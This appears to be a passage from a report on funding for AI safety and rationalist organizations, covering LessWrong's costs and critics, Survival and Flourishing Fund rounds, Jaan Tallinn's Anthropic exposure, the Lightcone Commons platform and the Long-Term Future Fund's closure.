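One critic said that Lightcone could run LessWrong for a tenth or a hundredth of the $1.4 million it was spending by doing less to manage the community. Habryka answered that forums with cheap software and little moderation rarely become anything like LessWrong, and that most online forums have been shrinking for decades.

The critic is probably right that just keeping the site online would cost far less. Lightcone's improvements are expensive, and one rewrite of the software took about eight months of staff time. A staff member said that often only one or two of the core team focus on LessWrong. But an unmoderated site might fill up with AI-generated posts. Lightcone's new moderation tools cut the time spent processing submissions by about 40 percent, which suggests that some of the spending saves money later.

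The 2020 survey somewhat supports Habryka, since LessWrong compared well with other organizations after accounting for its costs. The survey can't show whether a cheaper LessWrong would have done almost as well.

Donors can't solve the problem by giving money only for LessWrong. If Lightcone already plans to spend $1 million on the site and someone gives $300,000 for it, Lightcone can move $300,000 of its other money to another project. Habryka said this openly, though he also said he cares what donors want.

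### Does it take writing away from other blogs?

Another commenter objected to treating more activity on LessWrong as a benefit. He thought many of its writers would otherwise have their own blogs, which could reach more people. He also thought LessWrong encourages groupthink, because some users' votes count more than others' and writers can moderate comments on their own posts.

Lightcone had argued a year earlier that most of the good AI safety research on LessWrong is written only for the site and wouldn't exist in the same form elsewhere. One of its examples was an influential essay by Paul Christiano, but he already had a blog and might have published it there. A better example came from Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who said that LessWrong had made MIRI more comfortable publishing dialogues it had previously kept private. His account is evidence that LessWrong produced some new public writing,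 but not that it produced more than it displaced.

### Could the overall effect be harmful?

The most troubling objection came from a donor, apparently Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who had just given Lightcone $10,000. He wrote in late 2024 that the future might depend on whether the president and other powerful people take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously. That might depend on whether they associate the idea with respected scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio or with "nerdy weirdos". If so, LessWrong could have done more harm than good by making the idea look strange. He supported Lightcone anyway because he admired its honesty and thought it was one of the best places to give.

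The negative reactions to rationalist groups in the 2020 survey suggest that they have an image problem even among people who share many of their concerns. *Deciding to Win* asked Lightcone to add a note saying that hiring it didn't imply support for its other activities or philosophical views. But Lightcone's involvement didn't keep the vice president from reading *AI 2027* within months of its publication.

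LessWrong's influence on AI companies is just as difficult to judge. Habryka wrote that the leaders of at least four of the five largest companies had clearly been heavily influenced by its ideas, and he gave this as evidence that the site reaches important people. But those companies are building the systems that LessWrong's writers fear. The site did a great deal of good if it made their leaders more careful, but it may have done great harm if it helped convince them that powerful AI was possible and worth building first.

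Habryka has acknowledged this problem, writing in 2024 that the harmful effects of his wider social circle were probably about as large as the good ones, with "unclear overall sign", though he thought Lightcone itself had reduced the harm. Neither survey can settle the question, because Open Philanthropy asked people how LessWrong had affected their careers, not how it had affected the race to build AI.

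## What are the risks of depending on one donor, and is new money reducing them?

Tallinn paid for the whole of SFF's 2025 round, so a change in his fortune or his opinions could have ended it. In 2026 Moskovitz joined him as a donor to SFF, and Lightcone opened a funding platform with several more donors. Groups that lost Good Ventures' support now have more people to ask. But Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic, as did many of the people expected to give next, so the new money reduces the risk less than it would if the donors' investments were unrelated.

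### Tallinn's stake in Anthropic

Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026) places Tallinn between the companies building powerful AI and the organizations that want more scrutiny of them. It says he has helped direct about $150 million through SFF to more than 300 projects. Two of them, METR and Epoch AI, track what AI companies' models can do. MIRI goes further and wants governments to stop companies like Anthropic from building superintelligence.

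A donor who owns Anthropic shares might favor groups that go easy on the company, but SFF's grants don't fit this pattern. Its second- and third-largest recommendations in 2025 were for the AI Policy Institute and MIRI, and Anthropic would probably be worth less if either got the laws it wants. However, a list of grants can't show whether a grantee softened its criticism to avoid offending the donor.

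Shapira calls the connection a "delicious irony" and told applicants that they could in effect take Anthropic's money and use it for good. Tallinn has defended the investment against people who think he shouldn't have made it, but his defense doesn't cover how safe it is for a grantee to rely on him.

It isn't clear how much of his wealth is in Anthropic shares, but a fall in their price could reduce his giving. Suppose a donor has $1 billion, of which $800 million is in one company, and gives away 5 percent a year, or $50 million. If the shares lose half their value, the donor has $600 million left and, at the same rate, gives $30 million.

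This risk partly works in favor of critics of AI companies. They would have the most money when the companies were doing well, which is when they think the danger is growing, and the least when the companies were failing. The exception would be a serious accident or a strict new law that lowered the share price just as the public became interested in AI safety. Groups like MIRI might then have less money when they had their best chance to influence governments.

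### One round a year

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) ran two grant rounds a year from 2020 through 2023 and has run one main round a year since. For 2026, it set an application deadline of April 22 and planned to announce its recommendations in September and pay the grants before the end of the year.

A group that spends $100,000 a month and has $600,000 when it applies will run out of money in late October. By then it would know whether SFF had chosen it, but it might not have been paid. If it missed the April deadline, it would have to wait for the next round. If that round followed the same calendar, the money would arrive between September and December 2027, about a year and a half after the missed deadline. SFF's quick advances reduce this problem because most recipients are paid within a month of approval, but they are usually much smaller than grants from the regular rounds.

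Applicants also don't know in advance how much the Survival and Flourishing Fund will give. It publishes an estimate before each round and the total afterward.

| Round | Estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2021 | $9–10 million | $9.8 million |
| Second half of 2021 | $8–12 million | $9.6 million |
| First half of 2022 | $5–10 million | $8.1 million |
| Second half of 2022 | $8 million | $10 million |
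| First half of 2023 | $10 million | $21 million |
| Second half of 2023 | $9–21 million | $21.3 million, including $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants |
| 2024, main round | $5–15 million | $19.9 million |
| 2026, main round | $14–28 million | $63.6 million |

None of these totals fell below the estimate, and the 2019 and 2020 rounds also ended at or above the top of their estimates. The $20 million to $40 million that SFF announced for all of 2026 included three smaller rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, so the main round alone exceeded the estimate for the whole year. Tallinn's share, about $34 million, would have exceeded the main round's estimate without Moskovitz's contribution.

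Tallinn has so far given more than he promised. The extra money helps less than it might, because a group can't hire someone in April with money it first hears about in September. A larger total also doesn't protect any particular group. SFF warns applicants that past funding doesn't mean they will be funded again, and by 2026 its support for CFAR and for MIRI's own work had fallen to almost nothing.

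Matching pledges add another uncertainty, because a group doesn't know how much of the pledge it will receive until its own fundraiser ends. MIRI secured its full match only in the last week of December. Matching pledges made up about 28 percent of what SFF recommended in 2025 and roughly a quarter of Tallinn's share in 2026.

The pledges are supposed to make groups less dependent on SFF, but this works only if the matching money comes from new donors. A commenter who had received one of SFF's pledges wrote under Habryka's announcement of the new platform that donors would have given much of the matching money anyway. He also thought it would be very strange if Tallinn's gifts through one channel counted toward his pledge in another. If they did, Tallinn could pledge $200,000 through SFF and give the same group $200,000 elsewhere, and the group could collect the pledge without finding a new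 donor.

### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone launched its funding platform in July 2026. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) invites anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year to join. The platform uses a version of the S-process with many donors instead of one or two.

Funders each rank projects, evaluators or both in the order they would fund them. Those who want to fund the same thing split the cost in proportion to their total giving. Suppose one funder is giving $3 million in a round and another $1 million, and both think a project should get $100,000. The larger funder pays $75,000 and the smaller one $25,000. If the smaller funder thinks the project should get $150,000, he pays the other $50,000 alone.

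The platform addresses several complaints about SFF. Rounds are planned every three months, with decisions about two months after the deadline. Evaluators don't have to look at every application, which Mowshowitz considers the fix for the overload he saw at SFF. Applicants don't need a speculation grant first. The platform can pay individuals and arrange a charitable host for them, while SFF requires independent researchers to find a host before they apply. That would suit people like Wentworth and Lorell, who do agent foundations research without an institution.

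One reader complained that applicants could still wait up to five months. Habryka answered that the average wait would be closer to two months, that some funders would let trusted people make grants immediately, and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027.

For the first round he expected funders to give between $15 million and $25 million. His tentative list was:

| Funder | First round |
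|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others gave $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5 million |
| Anonymous donor | At least $3 million |
| Second anonymous donor | At least $2 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $2 million |
| AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund | About $2 million |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | About $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | About $100,000 |

The amounts listed total about $24.3 million, of which Tallinn accounts for 41 percent. That is an improvement on SFF's 2025 round, when he provided all the money. But he and Moskovitz together account for more than 60 percent, and Tallinn's gift was conditional on how much the others gave. Without Moskovitz, the others on the list would give about $9.3 million, slightly less than Tallinn required, so the round could have lost $15 million if Moskovitz had left. Funders could withdraw at any time until they locked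 in their final amounts, after which they had two months to pay or lose the right to take part again.

The evaluators are less varied than the donors. Of the seven whom Habryka had confirmed for the first round, two lead MIRI (Yudkowsky and Soares), and Habryka runs Lightcone. Mowshowitz is also from the rationality community. Katja Grace of AI Impacts will join later. A funder can bring an evaluator, but Habryka personally chooses the rest. He hopes to recruit people from outside his circle, such as Rohin Shah, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, but they hadn't agreed when he published the list.

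Habryka's announcement describes no rule like SFF's recusals. Funders can see who made each recommendation and can ignore an evaluator who favors his own employer, but a busy donor who delegates the decision may not check. Lightcone's staff rate every application before the evaluators read it, and one reader asked whether the staff's personal criteria would steer the money. The platform makes losing one donor less risky, but gives Lightcone and its friends more influence over who gets funded.

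It could also change how Lightcone supports itself. Funders pay a fee of 5 percent on top of their grants, with 2 percent going to the evaluators and 3 percent to the platform. Lightcone would receive $600,000 from a $20 million round. Four such rounds a year would bring in $2.4 million, more than the $2 million it asked donors for in its last appeal. Lightcone would keep less than that, because large funders get a discount and the platform costs money to run. It would also still depend heavily on Tallinn, who holds the mortgage on its campus.

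### Can Moskovitz's money now reach the groups Good Ventures dropped?

It already has, through his own gift to MIRI and apparently through SFF's 2026 grant to Lightcone. Good Ventures' restrictions evidently don't stop him from giving personally.

Lightcone Commons gives Moskovitz another way to fund the rationality community, but doesn't commit him to doing so. No funder or evaluator can block a grant that someone else wants to make, and each funder can restrict their own money however they like. Moskovitz could follow Yudkowsky's recommendations or exclude the rationality community completely. Habryka said Moskovitz would give about $10 million over the first year if the first round went well, but did not say that Moskovitz had dropped any of his objections.

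Even if Moskovitz refused to fund some groups, his money could still help them. Suppose Tallinn, giving $10 million, and Moskovitz, giving $5 million, both want to fund METR with $1.5 million. Tallinn pays $1 million and Moskovitz pays $500,000. Tallinn would have paid the full $1.5 million without Moskovitz, so he has another $500,000 for groups that Moskovitz won't support. Lightcone would also benefit from the platform's fee, which at the full rate of 3 percent would be $150,000 on Moskovitz's $5 million.

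By mid-November 2026, Lightcone Commons had decided the grants for its first round. The $24.3 million on Habryka's list is what funders said in July they might give, so it isn't evidence that any of the groups discussed here were paid. The 2026 money that can be traced to these groups did not come through Lightcone Commons.

| Organization | Money in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $10 million from Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor | Announced by MIRI as major new donations |
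| Lightcone | $3.0 million through SFF | Recommended, with payment due by the end of the year |
| Lightcone | $238,000 on Manifund | Total raised there by July 2026, including earlier years |
| AI Impacts | $351,000 through SFF | Recommended, with payment due by the end of the year |
| CFAR | $5,000 through SFF | Recommended, with payment due by the end of the year |
| Any of these groups, through Lightcone Commons | Not confirmed | First-round grants decided |

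The Manifund total includes $135,000 from four regrantors, people who choose where to send other people's money. The total has almost tripled since late 2025, but it is still small compared with what Lightcone needs each year.

### The Long-Term Future Fund closes

The field is also losing the Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing after making small grants since 2017, mostly to individuals and new projects. It gave away about $3 million in 2025. The fund still had money, but its managers thought their time was better spent on other work. Some of their favorite grants, such as those to individuals or companies, had also created legal and reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which hosted the fund.

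They decided to spend up to three-quarters of the remaining balance, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, and to give the rest to a new Transformative AI Fund under a different manager. Lightcone waived its fees on the money because Habryka had been one of the fund's managers.

About $2 million of the Commons' first round was therefore money that donors had already given to AI safety and related causes, and it won't be available for later rounds. Some of the fund's managers will keep making grants through the ARM Fund and the Commons, so the same people may review applications to both. Researchers they turned down used to be able to apply elsewhere, so the new fund, which has its own manager, may matter more to those researchers than its size suggests.

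The Commons is also attracting other money. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* takes applications for a separate fund sponsored by the research nonprofit Ought and also enters them in the platform's standard round.

### Donations from AI company employees

The largest sums of new money are still forecasts. Mowshowitz expects a lot of new philanthropic money from people who will be able to sell shares when Anthropic and OpenAI go public. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers wrote that other funders were already asking how to use billions of dollars from AI company employees. Mowshowitz has a financial reason to encourage such donors, since he earns 2 percent of the money they direct through him as an evaluator.

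Giving appears to be growing. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, reported that its running total rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026. These figures don't show how much came from AI company employees or whether any went to the groups in this report.

Even if the money arrives, much of it may go elsewhere. Mowshowitz thinks new donors are busy, know little about choosing grants, and often take a long time to give much away. They also have reason to fear that friends will treat them differently once they start giving. If they choose safe organizations, as he expects, a group like Redwood would do better than CFAR.

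An Anthropic employee might give to LessWrong because it shaped how they think about AI, but would probably find it harder to give to MIRI, which wants to stop the company's most important work. MIRI might raise more from former employees, or from those who stay because they think someone worse would replace them.

Employees' donations would also tie the field more closely to the companies' share prices. A group funded by Tallinn and 20 Anthropic employees would no longer depend on one person's opinion, but a fall in Anthropic's value could make all 21 donors poorer at once. Moskovitz is less exposed because most of his fortune came from Facebook and Asana.
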